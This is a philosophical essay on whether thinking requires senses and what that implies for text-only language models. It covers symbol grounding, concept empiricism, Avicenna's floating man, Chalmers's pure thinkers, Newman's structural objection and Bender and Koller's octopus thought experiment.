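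People may need to learn only a small number of words by some means other than definition. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) describes work in which Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. Some words form loops. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", for example, a learner has to learn one of them some other way. The researchers looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would leave no loops. There are many such sets, each containing about 1,000 words, and someone who knew all the words in any one of them could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions.

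The dictionary argument shows that definitions cannot be the source of all meaning. It doesn't show that the rest must come from the senses, because some concepts might be innate, or might get their content from their conceptual role, as most causal theorists accept for the concept of addition. Harnad's own scheme has exceptions. It needs words such as "not", "and" and "all" to combine the elementary symbols, and Harnad says that a word like "if" has a grammatical use but no referent, so the grounding problem doesn't arise for it. Yet people who understand "if" have understood something, and Harnad doesn't explain their understanding by anything they have sensed.

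Detectors may also fail to provide reference. Harnad grants that a likeness of a horse does not mean a horse, just as the image in a camera does not. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that his remedy does not solve the problem he raised. One reason to agree is that a horse detector will also respond to some mules, which raises the disjunction problem again.

### Functions built in and functions learned

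Fred Dretske's later work, mainly *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), offers a way to fill this gap. He distinguishes the functions a state has because of the system it belongs to from those it acquires later. A pressure gauge, for instance, has the function of indicating air pressure because its makers designed it to. If a climber pencils heights onto the dial, each position of the needle also acquires the function of indicating a height, which it does by indicating the pressure.

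Dretske thinks evolution takes the place of the makers for the senses. Natural selection gave the visual system the function of supplying information about properties such as colour, shape and movement, so its states represent these properties before the animal has learned anything. Concepts, by contrast, acquire their functions through learning. Suppose a bird gets sick after eating a butterfly with orange and black wings, and from then on avoids butterflies like it. An inner state that indicates these butterflies now makes the bird turn away. Learning gave the state this role because it indicated them, so on Dretske's account it has acquired the function of indicating them. If a harmless butterfly with the same markings triggers the state, the state misrepresents that butterfly.

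This improves on Dretske's earlier account by making content depend on why learning gave the state its role, rather than on when the learning period ended. But it is still not obvious whether the state got that role because it indicated a kind of butterfly or because it indicated a wing pattern.

On this theory, an animal's concepts depend on its senses because its learning has only sensory states to start from. But the theory does not seem to require every learner to start from sensory states. Dretske defined information in terms of probability, so a written report can carry it as well as an eye can. If a system learned to use states that carried information about butterflies it got from reports, those states could acquire functions too.

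### Whether anyone can learn a simple concept

Harnad and Dretske assume that a creature can learn a concept it did not have before. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that this is impossible for simple concepts. He thought we learn a concept by forming and testing hypotheses about what falls under it. A child learning GREEN would have to consider the hypothesis that the things adults call "green" are the green ones, and she can't consider it unless she already has GREEN.

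Fodor's argument does not apply to complex concepts, since a learner can build the hypothesis from concepts she already has. An empiricist might therefore grant that a few sensory concepts are innate and say that people construct the rest from them. Fodor replied that hardly any concepts have definitions, in sensory terms or any others. For example, "paint" cannot be defined as "cover with paint", because an exploding paint factory may cover bystanders with paint without painting them. If most everyday concepts have no definitions, they are simple, and by his argument nobody learns them. He concluded that they are innate, even CARBURETTOR. He later put more weight on the idea that experience triggers concepts without teaching them.

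Few philosophers believe that the concept CARBURETTOR is innate, and the weak point in the argument seems to be its account of learning. The network in Harnad's proposal acquires a horse detector by adjusting its connections in response to feedback, without ever forming a hypothesis about horses. Fodor could fairly answer that acquiring a detector is not yet acquiring a concept, but he would then need to say what is missing and why it could not be learned.

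Even if Fodor is right, people may need senses to acquire concepts, because something has to trigger the concepts. His argument instead challenges the constitutive claim that concepts are made of sensory material.

### Concepts made from perception

In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defends a constitutive claim. He proposes that when a person attends to some component of her experience, such as a cat's purr, her brain stores a partial record of the neural activity involved. Records of the same component accumulate and form what he calls a simulator, which can partly recreate that activity later. On his account, thinking about purring consists in simulating it, though the simulation need not be a conscious image. Barsalou contrasts these perceptual symbols with amodal ones, which belong to no particular sense and are related to things as arbitrarily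 as the word "chair" is to chairs.

Barsalou argues that there is little direct evidence for amodal symbols, and that nobody has explained how the brain converts perceptual states into them. He also thinks they would be redundant, because if an amodal symbol for dogs gets its meaning from perceptual memories of dogs, the brain could use the memories instead. The same argument applies to Harnad's elementary symbols, which are arbitrary names attached to detectors. Barsalou also cites findings that damage to the visual system disrupts thinking about kinds people know mainly by sight, such as birds.

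The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a related view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). He holds that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations, or combinations of them, which people store in memory and use to think about things. But he separates what a concept is made of from what it refers to. A person's concept DOG may consist of memories of how dogs look and sound. It refers to dogs because dogs reliably activate it and because an encounter with dogs led the person to form it. Prinz combines Hume's account of what thoughts are made of with a causal theory of reference. This lets him say that people in 1750 could think about H₂O using only memories of how water looks, feels and tastes.

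Abstract concepts are the obvious difficulty for this view. In Barsalou's account of one everyday sense of TRUTH, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulates the scene and looks at the sky. She can call the sentence true if the simulation fits what she sees, and false if it does not. On his account, the concept comes from many such experiences. He suggests that they start at birth, since an infant expects food or comfort and then either gets it or does not. He treats OR similarly. A person who remembers that something stood between a tree and a barn, but not what it was, imagines a horse there and then a cow. Prinz favours a similar account of TRUTH, based on matching a representation against perception.

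This is a plausible account of how someone checks a claim about a visible scene. But people also think it is true that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and there is no scene to compare with that claim. *Perceiving abstract concepts* (1999), a commentary published with Barsalou's paper, objects that his theory makes no clear, testable predictions about specific abstract concepts and doesn't appear to distinguish TRUTH from TRUE. Another problem is that the thinker makes the comparison in her mind and notices the result by introspection. Barsalou counts introspection as a source of perceptual symbols, but Chalmers initially excludes it from the senses. A being with no outer senses that could only form expectations about its own next thought, and notice whether they were right, would have something like the experience Barsalou describes.

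In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?*, a popular article on cognition, contrasts the numeral "2", which represents two only by convention, with a pair of dots, which represents it by being two things. An empiricist can start from this contrast and suggest that the concept TWO is perhaps a record of many such pairs, formed by attending only to their number. People can also see at a glance that there are two of something, and they can count larger collections using memorised number words. This proposal is reasonable for small numbers, but no remembered scene distinguishes 1,000 things from 1,001. To count them, a person has to follow the rule of giving each thing exactly one number word. It is hard to say which sense gives her this rule, even though she can hear the words and see the things.

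### Sense-specific and sense-neutral representations

Barsalou and Prinz both appeal to experiments in which people seem to use perception while thinking. In a methodological critique of concept empiricism, the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that such experiments show less than empiricists suppose. Defenders of amodal concepts have never denied that people sometimes use imagery, so finding that people use it in some task doesn't show that they lack amodal concepts. An amodal theory can also predict the same results, given suitable assumptions about how the mind processes its symbols. And even if some concepts, such as CAT, are perceptual, others, such as TWO, might not be.

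In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Barsalou (2016) replies that his opponents treat the amodal view as true by default whenever a prediction of his own fails. For example, some researchers find brain areas that respond both to the word "dog" and to a picture of a dog, and conclude that these areas contain amodal symbols. Barsalou points out that the word and the picture might both bring back a visual memory of how dogs move. Patients who have lost control of their movements but still understand action verbs might similarly rely on what the actions look like. He also reports the neuroscientist Alex Martin's remark that most researchers who say "amodal" mean "multimodal", which describes a representation that combines several senses.

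These are good replies to the experiments, but they don't answer Machery's point about TWO. Barsalou's position in 2016 allows for more abstraction than the label "empiricist" suggests. He calls the view that concepts reduce to sensory and motor representations a dead end, and notes that none of the 15 articles he is discussing defends it. He accepts that the brain may have areas devoted to abstract features such as magnitude. In a study he describes, thinking about the concept ARITHMETIC activated part of the brain that was also active in a numerical task. He suggests that such areas register magnitude directly, much as other areas register colour.

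It seems a stretch to call a brain area sensory if it responds to magnitude whichever sense supplies it. Hilary Barth and colleagues reported in 2003 that adults could compare a number of flashes with a number of tones nearly as accurately as they could compare two sets of flashes. This would be surprising if people represented number separately in vision and in hearing, so it suggests that adults' representation of approximate number belongs to no particular sense. It does not show that this representation developed without perception, because the participants had been seeing and hearing all their lives. Researchers have meanwhile widened the notion of grounding. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, include regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, among the things that shape grounding.

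Chalmers distinguishes weak concept empiricism, the view that some concepts are partly made of sensory experience or sensory representations, from strong concept empiricism, the view that all of them are. Nearly everyone accepts the weak claim for the concept RED. On the strong claim, he cites a 2023 review by Barbara Kaup and colleagues. He summarises it as finding that sense-specific and sense-neutral representations are both central to human thinking, and that the evidence strongly favours sense-neutral ones in abstract domains such as mathematics. If this is right, the strong claim is probably false even of humans.

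Extending the strong claim to machines would be harder still. Barsalou's evidence concerns human brains, which on his account reuse their perceptual systems for thinking, and a machine might not be organised this way. Chalmers reads Barsalou as allowing that AI systems might have amodal concepts. In the paper Chalmers cites, Barsalou says that Machery's theory may describe a way to build a robot, though not the more interesting robots that engineers have been building. This grudging remark is what one would expect from a theory of how human brains happen to work.

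### What these writers infer about language models

In 2024 Harnad admitted that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, and thought they should surprise everyone else, but he still denied that it understands. He compares it to a dictionary, whose words depend on what the lexicographers had seen and done. A reader with senses can learn a new word from ChatGPT because she already understands the words in the definition, but in Harnad's view the model understands none of them. This conclusion depends on the disputed step from the claim that words cannot all be learned by definition to the claim that some must be learned through the senses. Harnad also holds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that ChatGPT feels nothing. If so, adding a camera to ChatGPT would not be enough to make it understand.

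Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy asked a narrower question, whether models trained on text give a good account of what people know when they know a word. People can use words to describe what is in front of them, pursue their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words, and change their beliefs when told something. Lake and Murphy argued that the models of the time learned patterns in text and were too weakly connected to perception, action and goals to explain these abilities. They conceded that the models already had a broad range of linguistic skills, and psychologists were comparing the models' output with people's judgements of how similar words are. They wrote before ChatGPT. Engineers have since trained text models to follow instructions and cope with unfamiliar phrases, so those two abilities seem to depend less on perception than Lake and Murphy suggested, though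 a model still needs some input from the scene in front of it to describe that scene.

In a 2022 essay in *Noema*, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued that language expresses only a small part of what people know, and that much of the rest is in images or practical skills. They thought that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. They called the common sense of language models "skin deep", but granted that the models have some knowledge and a shallow understanding, and that this is enough for many purposes. Their conclusion is therefore weaker than that of the sceptical argument, which is that language models have no genuine thought.

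## The case that thought is possible without any senses

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (d. 1037) asked his readers to imagine that God creates a man all at once, fully grown and with a working mind. The man floats in air or in a void and feels no breeze. He sees nothing, and his limbs do not touch one another. *Selections on the Floating Man* contains two translated passages from Avicenna, including a shorter version in which the man also hears nothing. Avicenna holds that this man would still know that he exists, although he would not know that he has a body or that anything exists outside him.

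Avicenna was asking what a soul is, not whether thought needs senses. Aristotle had defined the soul as the perfection of a living body, but Avicenna objected that this explains only how the soul is related to a body and leaves out what it is in itself. *The Thought Experimental Method* (Adamson and Benevich, 2018) explains his answer by a comparison with triangles. We can understand what a triangle is without thinking of its sides as equal, so equal sides are not part of what it is to be a triangle. Similarly, the floating man can grasp his own existence without thinking of a body, so a relation to a body is not part of what a soul is. *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time* (Kaukua, 2020) argues instead that Avicenna wanted to show that the soul exists independently of the body.

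On either reading, the argument seems to commit the masked man fallacy. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, illustrates it with someone who is aware of Peter Parker but not of Spiderman, and wrongly infers that they are two people. The floating man's soul might likewise be part of his body without his realising it. Adamson and Benevich defend Avicenna by appealing to his theory of knowledge, which holds that anyone who properly considers a thing's essence can grasp every feature that belongs to it. They admit that this assumption is controversial.

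The fallacy doesn't affect a more modest use of the case. Matthew of Aquasparta, a later medieval philosopher, took the floating man to show that self-consciousness does not require sensory knowledge. This could be true even if the soul is part of the body, provided that the man really thinks about himself. Avicenna doesn't argue that he does, but expects an insightful reader to see it. Hume could have replied that a man who has had no impressions has no ideas either, unless perhaps he feels an emotion such as fear.

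Almotahari's *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation* compares the floating man with a less demanding case that Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1975. Anscombe imagines herself floating in a tank of tepid water, unable to see or speak, her whole body numb, and telling herself that she won't let this happen again. It is easy to agree that she could think this, but she has sensed things all her life. The floating man has never sensed anything, so he is better evidence against the empiricists if he can think, but it is also easier for them to deny that he can.

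Avicenna's floating man still has senses. His eyes and skin work but have nothing to respond to, he may feel the position of his limbs, and Avicenna allows that he might imagine a hand. The sense-thought thesis says that thinking requires the capacity to sense, not its use, so he could think without being a counterexample. Chalmers suggests extending the case by arguing that thinking cannot depend on a capacity the thinker has never used. This is plausible if senses matter because they supply the materials of thought, since an unused sense supplies nothing. It is less plausible on Barsalou's view that thinking reuses the brain's perceptual systems, because those systems might be necessary for thought even in someone whose eyes had never sent them a signal.

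### Chalmers's pure thinkers

Chalmers describes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no imagery or other quasi-sensory capacities.

There are probably no human examples of thought without any senses. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, could touch, smell and taste, and she was not born deaf or blind. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel invented a mathematical genius called Zoe who has no sensory experiences, pains, pleasures or emotions, but she used to have sensory experiences and her brain still processes sensory information. The AI system in Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake* is a closer example, because it gradually begins to think without having any senses. It may hear voices in its head, which would be a kind of imagery, but we can imagine a similar system that doesn't.

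Suppose that this system thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid's proof, for example, starts from any finite list of primes and considers the number

N = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + 1

Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides N. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N has a prime factor that isn't on the list. No step depends on how anything looks or feels, although people often use diagrams or written symbols to follow the proof.

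Chalmers argues from this case as follows:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater.
3. There is no defeater in this case.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the unrestricted sense-thought thesis is false.

A defeater is a reason to think that the being is not really conceivable, or that it is conceivable but impossible. For example, we can conceive of water without hydrogen, but on the usual view it is impossible, because being H₂O is the hidden essence of water.

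Thinking might have a hidden essence too. Suppose researchers found that all human thinking involves a certain state, T, and that nothing can be in T without senses. They might conclude that thinking is T. The arithmetical system would then be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

Chalmers doubts that our concept of thinking works this way. He holds that a Martian whose brain had nothing in common with ours could still think if it met the conditions that are part of the concept. He adds that even if schminking were not thinking, a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. This second reply makes the sceptic's conclusion less interesting, though it doesn't show that pure thinkers are possible. If a schminking machine can discover proofs and correct its own mistakes, it is unclear why we should care that it lacks T.

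### Five theories that might rule them out

Several theories of mind could supply such a hidden essence. Chalmers considers five, and distinguishes a weak version of each, which applies to some thoughts, from a strong version, which applies to all of them. Only a strong version would show that pure thinkers are impossible.

The first is strong concept empiricism, which already looks doubtful for human thinking about mathematics. Chalmers also replies that findings about humans need not hold for machines, but this reply depends on his claim that thinking has no hidden essence. Someone who identifies thinking with what happens in humans would apply those findings to everything that thinks.

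Strong externalism is the view that all thought consists partly in relations to the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers accepts this for thoughts about water. He also accepts, following Burge, that a person can possess any concept, even TWO, through deference, which is a relation to other speakers. But deference is only one way of possessing TWO, so this doesn't show that a thinker who works out sums for herself needs any such relation.

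This is a good reply to Putnam and Burge, whose examples concern particular kinds of thought. Teleosemantics is a more serious threat, because its standard version implies that a pure thinker that came about by chance, like Swampman, would have no thoughts. But the theory doesn't obviously require senses. Engineers could build many arithmetical systems, keep those that reason correctly, and vary them over many generations. The resulting system's states might then have functions, even though none of its ancestors could sense anything. So a strong externalist has reason to rule out some pure thinkers, but not all of them.

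The strong extended mind thesis holds that all thinking consists partly in actively using things outside the body. The idea comes from a 1998 paper by Chalmers and Andy Clark. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it much as other people use their memories. This argument can't support the strong thesis, because it depends on the assumption that other people's memories are inside their heads.

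Of the remaining two theories, the strong embodied view holds that all thinking consists partly in bodily processes, and the strong enactive view holds that it consists partly in movement. Chalmers cites recent reviews that find the weak versions of these views much more plausible. He accepts that doing arithmetic may require mental action, such as deciding to carry a digit, but doubts that it requires the capacity to move a body. Defenders of the strong enactive view could point out that children learn to count by pointing at things, and that adults may use parts of the motor system while they calculate. But adult calculation could still involve nothing bodily even if children learn to count by pointing. Motor activity in adults would be stronger evidence, but researchers would have to show that it is part of the calculation and doesn't just accompany it.

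All five replies leave a gap, because showing that TWO contains nothing sensory doesn't show that a being with no sensory concepts could have it. A mind might need some thoughts about things it can perceive before any of its states count as thoughts, even if its mathematical thoughts contain nothing perceptual. Many readers take Kant's remark about empty thoughts to suggest something like this. This view is not one of the five theories, and the evidence about particular human concepts doesn't exclude it, because all of that evidence comes from people who also have sensory concepts. But anyone who holds the view needs to explain why arithmetic would depend on perception in this way.

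### How much conceivability can show

One objection to Chalmers is that conceiving of something is weak evidence that it is possible. Someone who hasn't tried the division may seem to conceive that 1,001 is prime, but it equals 7 × 11 × 13 and could not have been prime. His second premise allows for such mistakes, because the calculation is a defeater. But we don't yet have a settled theory of thinking, so there may be a defeater we haven't found. Chalmers admits that his arguments are not conclusive and that researchers might still discover a hidden essence.

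It is also unclear what we are imagining when we imagine a pure thinker. We can imagine a machine that goes through the steps of Euclid's proof. Searle would say that it manipulates symbols without understanding them, and imagining the steps in more detail wouldn't settle whether he is right. We can stipulate that the machine understands the proof, but someone who thinks this is impossible will say that we have described something impossible. Avicenna faces a similar problem. Adamson and Benevich report that the scholar Michael Marmura accused Avicenna of assuming that the floating man would be aware of himself. They reply that this is a premise of Avicenna's argument, not its conclusion, but that reply doesn't help someone who uses the case to show that such a man can think.

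These are good reasons not to treat the argument as a proof. They do less to help the sceptic about language models, because her second premise is a claim about every possible thinker. Nobody can establish such a claim by observing that all known thinkers have senses. She needs a theory that explains why senses are necessary, and Chalmers's survey suggests that the best-known theories of this kind either concern only some thoughts or lack support. It is reasonable to conclude that pure thinkers may be possible, and that nobody has yet given a strong reason to think they aren't.

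### What a pure thinker could think about

If pure thinkers are possible, they could think about more than arithmetic. Chalmers asks whether each kind of concept has a Twin Earth case and whether the senses are essential to having it. If the answer to both is no, he thinks a pure thinker could have the concept.

| Kind of concept | Examples | Could a pure thinker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic | AND, EXIST, TWO, PLUS | Yes |
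| The self and its thoughts | I, THINK, JUDGE | Yes |
| Metaphysics, causation and meaning | PART, CAUSE, LAW, TRUTH | Yes |
| Space and time | LARGE, BEFORE | Space as mathematicians describe it; time perhaps more fully |
| Sensory qualities | RED, PAINFUL, LOUD | Only in part |
| Bodily action | WALKING, DANCING | Only in part |
| Perceived things | THIS, THAT | No |
| Particular things and natural kinds | BARACK OBAMA, WATER | Only through a description |

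So a pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also think about the world outside itself, for instance that another thinker exists or that something causes its thoughts. It could even consider detailed scientific hypotheses of the form "there are quantities q, r and s that stand in such-and-such lawful relations". Chalmers calls these structural hypotheses. They describe how things are related without using concepts that come from perceiving them.

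Chalmers separates the question of whether a being without senses can think from the question of whether it could have reasons for its beliefs, because a being can have a thought without having evidence for it. If it can introspect, it can observe patterns in its own thinking, ask what would explain them, and it might develop a small science of its own mind. It could also get a concept of time by noticing that its thoughts follow one another. Without introspection, it could still prove theorems, but it would have little basis for accepting one hypothesis about the outside world over another.

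A thinker without senses is substantially limited in what it can think about. It perceives nothing, so it cannot pick out objects in its surroundings as "this" or "that", though it might be able to use "this" for one of its own thoughts. It has no causal connection to Obama, so at best it could think of him as the person with certain characteristics, described using concepts it already had. The same is true of water. Being able to read would change this considerably, since people often learn about politicians from newspapers.

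The philosopher Catherine Wilson thinks that if Descartes's theory were true, souls after death would be almost nothing. They would see and hear nothing, feel no pain or pleasure, and be capable at most of thought without images. Chalmers agrees that such a life would not be much fun, but replies that a being that can do mathematics and wonder about the causes of its thoughts is a good deal more than almost nothing.

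He thinks of pure thinkers as conscious, since there may be an experience of thinking that is not sensory. But the argument doesn't require them to be conscious. Someone who believes that all conscious experience is sensory can still accept pure thinkers if they allow that a being with no conscious experience can think.

### Mary and the concept of red

According to the table, a pure thinker has concepts such as RED "only in part". Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary shows what this might mean. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room. She has learned all the physical facts about colour, including which wavelengths ripe tomatoes reflect and what happens in people's brains when they look at them. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts she knew were therefore not all the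 facts.

We don't need to accept his conclusion about physical facts to use the example. While still in the room, Mary can truly say that blood is red and that red is more similar to orange than to green. Her word "red" refers to the colour, because she uses it with the meaning other people give it, and she knows a great deal about how red relates to other colours. She still seems to lack something most people have. Some philosophers say it is a piece of knowledge, and others, such as David Lewis, say it is a set of abilities, like imagining red or recognising it by sight. On either account, she has the concept but does not fully grasp it.

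Unlike Mary, a pure thinker has no experience of black, white or anything else, and without a language it cannot rely on what other people mean by "red". It can rely only on the structure of the colours. In his slides, Chalmers compares the pure thinker to a person with red-green colour blindness, who can know how red is related to other colours without having the usual sensory concept of red.

The missing concept might limit Mary's reasoning less than one would expect. Chalmers suggests that if she were an ideal reasoner, it is unclear that seeing red would let her answer any question she couldn't already answer in the room. Seeing red might still make some questions easier for an ordinary person in her position. Mary could therefore do as well as anyone on a written test about colour with only a partial grasp of RED, so a good score would not show that the person taking the test fully grasps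 the concept.

### Content from conceptual role

If a pure thinker's concepts don't get their content from the senses, they must get it from something else. One candidate is conceptual role, which most causal theorists already accept as the source of content for logical and numerical concepts. The philosopher Ned Block developed a general theory of this kind. One of his examples is Newton's equation

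f = m × a

which relates force, mass and acceleration. It is not exactly a definition of any of the three. Someone comes to understand all of them together by learning how they are connected, and many people who use the equation competently could not say what mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that a word's meaning is more than what it refers to. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there could not be one, and "aphid-sized accordion" although presumably nobody has made one. Their main example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an electronic record. Roughly, something is a postage stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards became a way to pay,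 people understood at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

Logical words are the clearest case. In Piantadosi and Hill's view, a symbol means "and" only if combining it with symbols for "true" and "false" gives "true" when both parts are true and "false" otherwise. A system whose states interact in this way has the concept, whatever the states are made of and whether or not they began as perceptions.

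Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can't tell whether a language model understands words from its training data alone. We have to examine how its internal states are related. They think training on text could produce the right relations, because the people who wrote the text used concepts that were related in those ways. Similarly, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon because gravity moves it. They also mention AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it was never shown a zinc ion, it often positions the surrounding parts of a protein correctly, as if one were there. This shows that a network can learn about things its data do not mention, but not that text contains everything needed to learn a human concept. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the match between models and people is incomplete, and that a body and senses like ours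 might produce the richest understanding.

Millière and Buckner describe several difficulties. If a concept's content depends on all its connections, then any change of belief might change the content of every concept a person has, and two people would rarely share one. It is also unclear whether the statistical associations in a language model amount to inferences, which can be correct or incorrect. Finally, in Block's original theory, a concept's role includes its connections to sensory inputs and to behaviour. A theory that includes these connections supports the claim that a pure thinker could have a concept only if the rest of the role is enough for having that concept. It plausibly is enough for AND, whose role consists entirely of inferences, but hardly for RED.

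Chalmers also holds that many concepts get their content from their role. But while Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of that role and offer an alternative to theories that explain meaning by reference or truth, Chalmers holds that the thoughts of his pure thinkers have truth conditions. A pure thinker's thought that there is another thinker, for example, is true if there is one and false if there isn't. He suggests that human thought has two layers of content, one that comes from acquaintance with experience and includes colour and felt space, and another that comes from the internal role of concepts and includes logic, mathematics and causation. A pure thinker has the second layer and very little of the first.

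Truth conditions matter because a representation must be able to be correct or incorrect. A pattern of connections that nothing could make true or false would not be about the world. Piantadosi and Hill's examples do not count against truth conditions. No perpetual motion machine exists, so the thought that someone has built one is false, but we understand what would make it true. The examples show that a concept can be meaningful even when it applies to nothing, which is compatible with either view.

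### Why structure may not be enough

A more serious problem for both views is that if a thinker knows only the relations between things, more than one set of things may fit those relations.

Suppose there are twelve hues at equal distances round a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and number them from 0 to 11 with red at 0. How similar two hues are depends only on how far apart they are. A pure thinker has twelve labels, L₀ to L₁₁, and knows how similar the thing behind each label is to all the others. There are 479,001,600 ways of matching the labels with the hues, and nearly all of them get some of the similarities wrong. But some get every similarity right. L₀ can go with any of the twelve hues, and the other labels can then follow in order in either direction:

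Lₙ ↔ hue (k + n)  or  Lₙ ↔ hue (k − n)

Here k is the hue that goes with L₀, and the numbering starts again at 0 after 11. Since there are twelve choices for k and two directions, 24 matchings preserve all the similarities. The pure thinker cannot tell which is correct.

It could find the right matching by learning the hues of only two labels. If it learns that L₀ is red, two matchings remain, one for each direction, and L₃ could be hue 3 or hue 9. If it also learns which hue L₃ is, one matching remains. Learning the hue of L₆ instead would not help, because hue 6 is six steps from red in both directions.

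The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more general objection in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* summarises his charge as being that such knowledge is true but trivial. Consider the hypothesis that there are three things and some relation that the first has to the second and the second has to the third, but that the first does not have to the third. Take any three things, such as a teapot, the Moon and a sock, and define a relation as a list of pairs:

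R = {(teapot, Moon), (Moon, sock)}

R has the required structure, so the hypothesis is true. We can make a list like this for any structure if there are enough things to put in it. The hypothesis therefore implies only that at least three things exist.

Newman argued that a defender of Russell cannot dismiss R as fictitious and must instead call some relations "important" and others "trivial", a distinction that is much harder to justify. Russell accepted that this was a serious problem for his view. If Newman is right, a pure thinker that supposes there are quantities standing in such-and-such relations supposes almost nothing about the world.

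*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a given structure, and our knowledge reduces to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that things actually have, which is far from trivial, but we do not know which thing is which. The circle of hues fits the second reading, because the pure thinker knows that the relation is similarity. Votsis (2003), in *Is structure not enough?*, defends Russell by arguing that Newman never showed structural knowledge to be uninformative, and that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for.

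A simple reply is that colours don't really form an even circle. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and some parts of the circle contain more distinguishable shades than others. Turning or flipping the circle puts these features in the wrong places, so there may be only one way of matching labels with colours. This settles which label goes with which colour, but it doesn't answer Newman's question. The numbers that a paint manufacturer uses to specify colours could have exactly the same uneven structure. There would then also be only one way of matching the labels with those numbers, so the structure alone doesn't show that the labels stand for colours.

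Connections with other concepts help in a similar way. Red is the colour of blood and fire, and people associate it with warmth and danger. These facts distinguish RED from GREEN even if the two occupy matching places in the circle. But a pure thinker's concepts of blood and fire are also structural, so we can ask the same question about them. More connections make it less likely that some unrelated set of things happens to fit, but they cannot rule out Newman's artificial relations, because we can list pairs to fit a network of any size.

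A better reply to Newman is that some relational concepts have a fixed meaning and can't stand for just any relation. Chalmers does not discuss Newman's objection in his address, but his list of structural concepts includes CAUSE and LAW, which Russell's critics would not allow. If a pure thinker understands causation directly, its thought that something causes its thoughts is not trivial. Listing a teapot and a thought together doesn't make the teapot cause the thought.

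The question is then whether a being without senses could understand causation directly. Rudolf Carnap responded to the problem, also in 1928, by counting only relations that correspond to something that can be experienced. An empiricist could use a similar restriction to argue that pure thinkers understand no relations in the outside world. But not all experience comes from the outer senses. Hume traced the idea of causal necessity to a feeling inside us, the mind's habit of passing from one thing to what usually follows it. A pure thinker that can introspect might notice one thought leading to another and get the idea of causation from that. One that cannot introspect would need to have the concept innately or get it from its role in reasoning. If it gets the concept from its role in reasoning, it is harder to see what excludes Newman's artificial relations.

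The objection has little force for arithmetic. Many philosophers of mathematics think that being the number two is just having a certain place in the sequence of numbers. If they are right, anyone who grasps the structure of the sequence grasps the numbers, and a pure thinker could fully understand that two and two make four. This example alone would refute the unrestricted sense-thought thesis. The objection has more force for thoughts about colours, people and places. Introspection gives a pure thinker a few fixed points, such as "this thought", but none of them is a colour or a person. The thinker would have to get fixed points of those kinds from outside, although the circle of hues suggests that it might not need many.

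## Whether text can pass on contact with the world

Anyone who has heard of Aristotle can ask a question about him, though nobody alive has met him. Many people also talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech. Other people's words connect them to Aristotle and to elms. A text-only model takes in the same kind of words, and far more of them than anyone could read. If those words do not connect the model to these things, people must have something the model lacks, and philosophers disagree about what that could be.

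### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

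The octopus may pass as B as long as A wants only small talk, because its replies need only be coherent. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the device even if it had the materials. It has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and it sends that. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller think this is only because she supplies the reply's meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because the task requires matching words with real things.

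The argument relies on their definition of meaning. They call the observable part of language, such as sounds or marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to convey. M contains each pair (e, i) in which e can be used to evoke i, and understanding e means working out i from it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. Since the training text contains only expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning even in principle.

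Bender and Koller give a similar example from programming, in which engineers train a model on all the Java code shared on GitHub and then ask it to run a program. The request seems unfair, which they say is the point, because nothing in the training data showed what the programs do. But colleagues pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller replied that a system could learn some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

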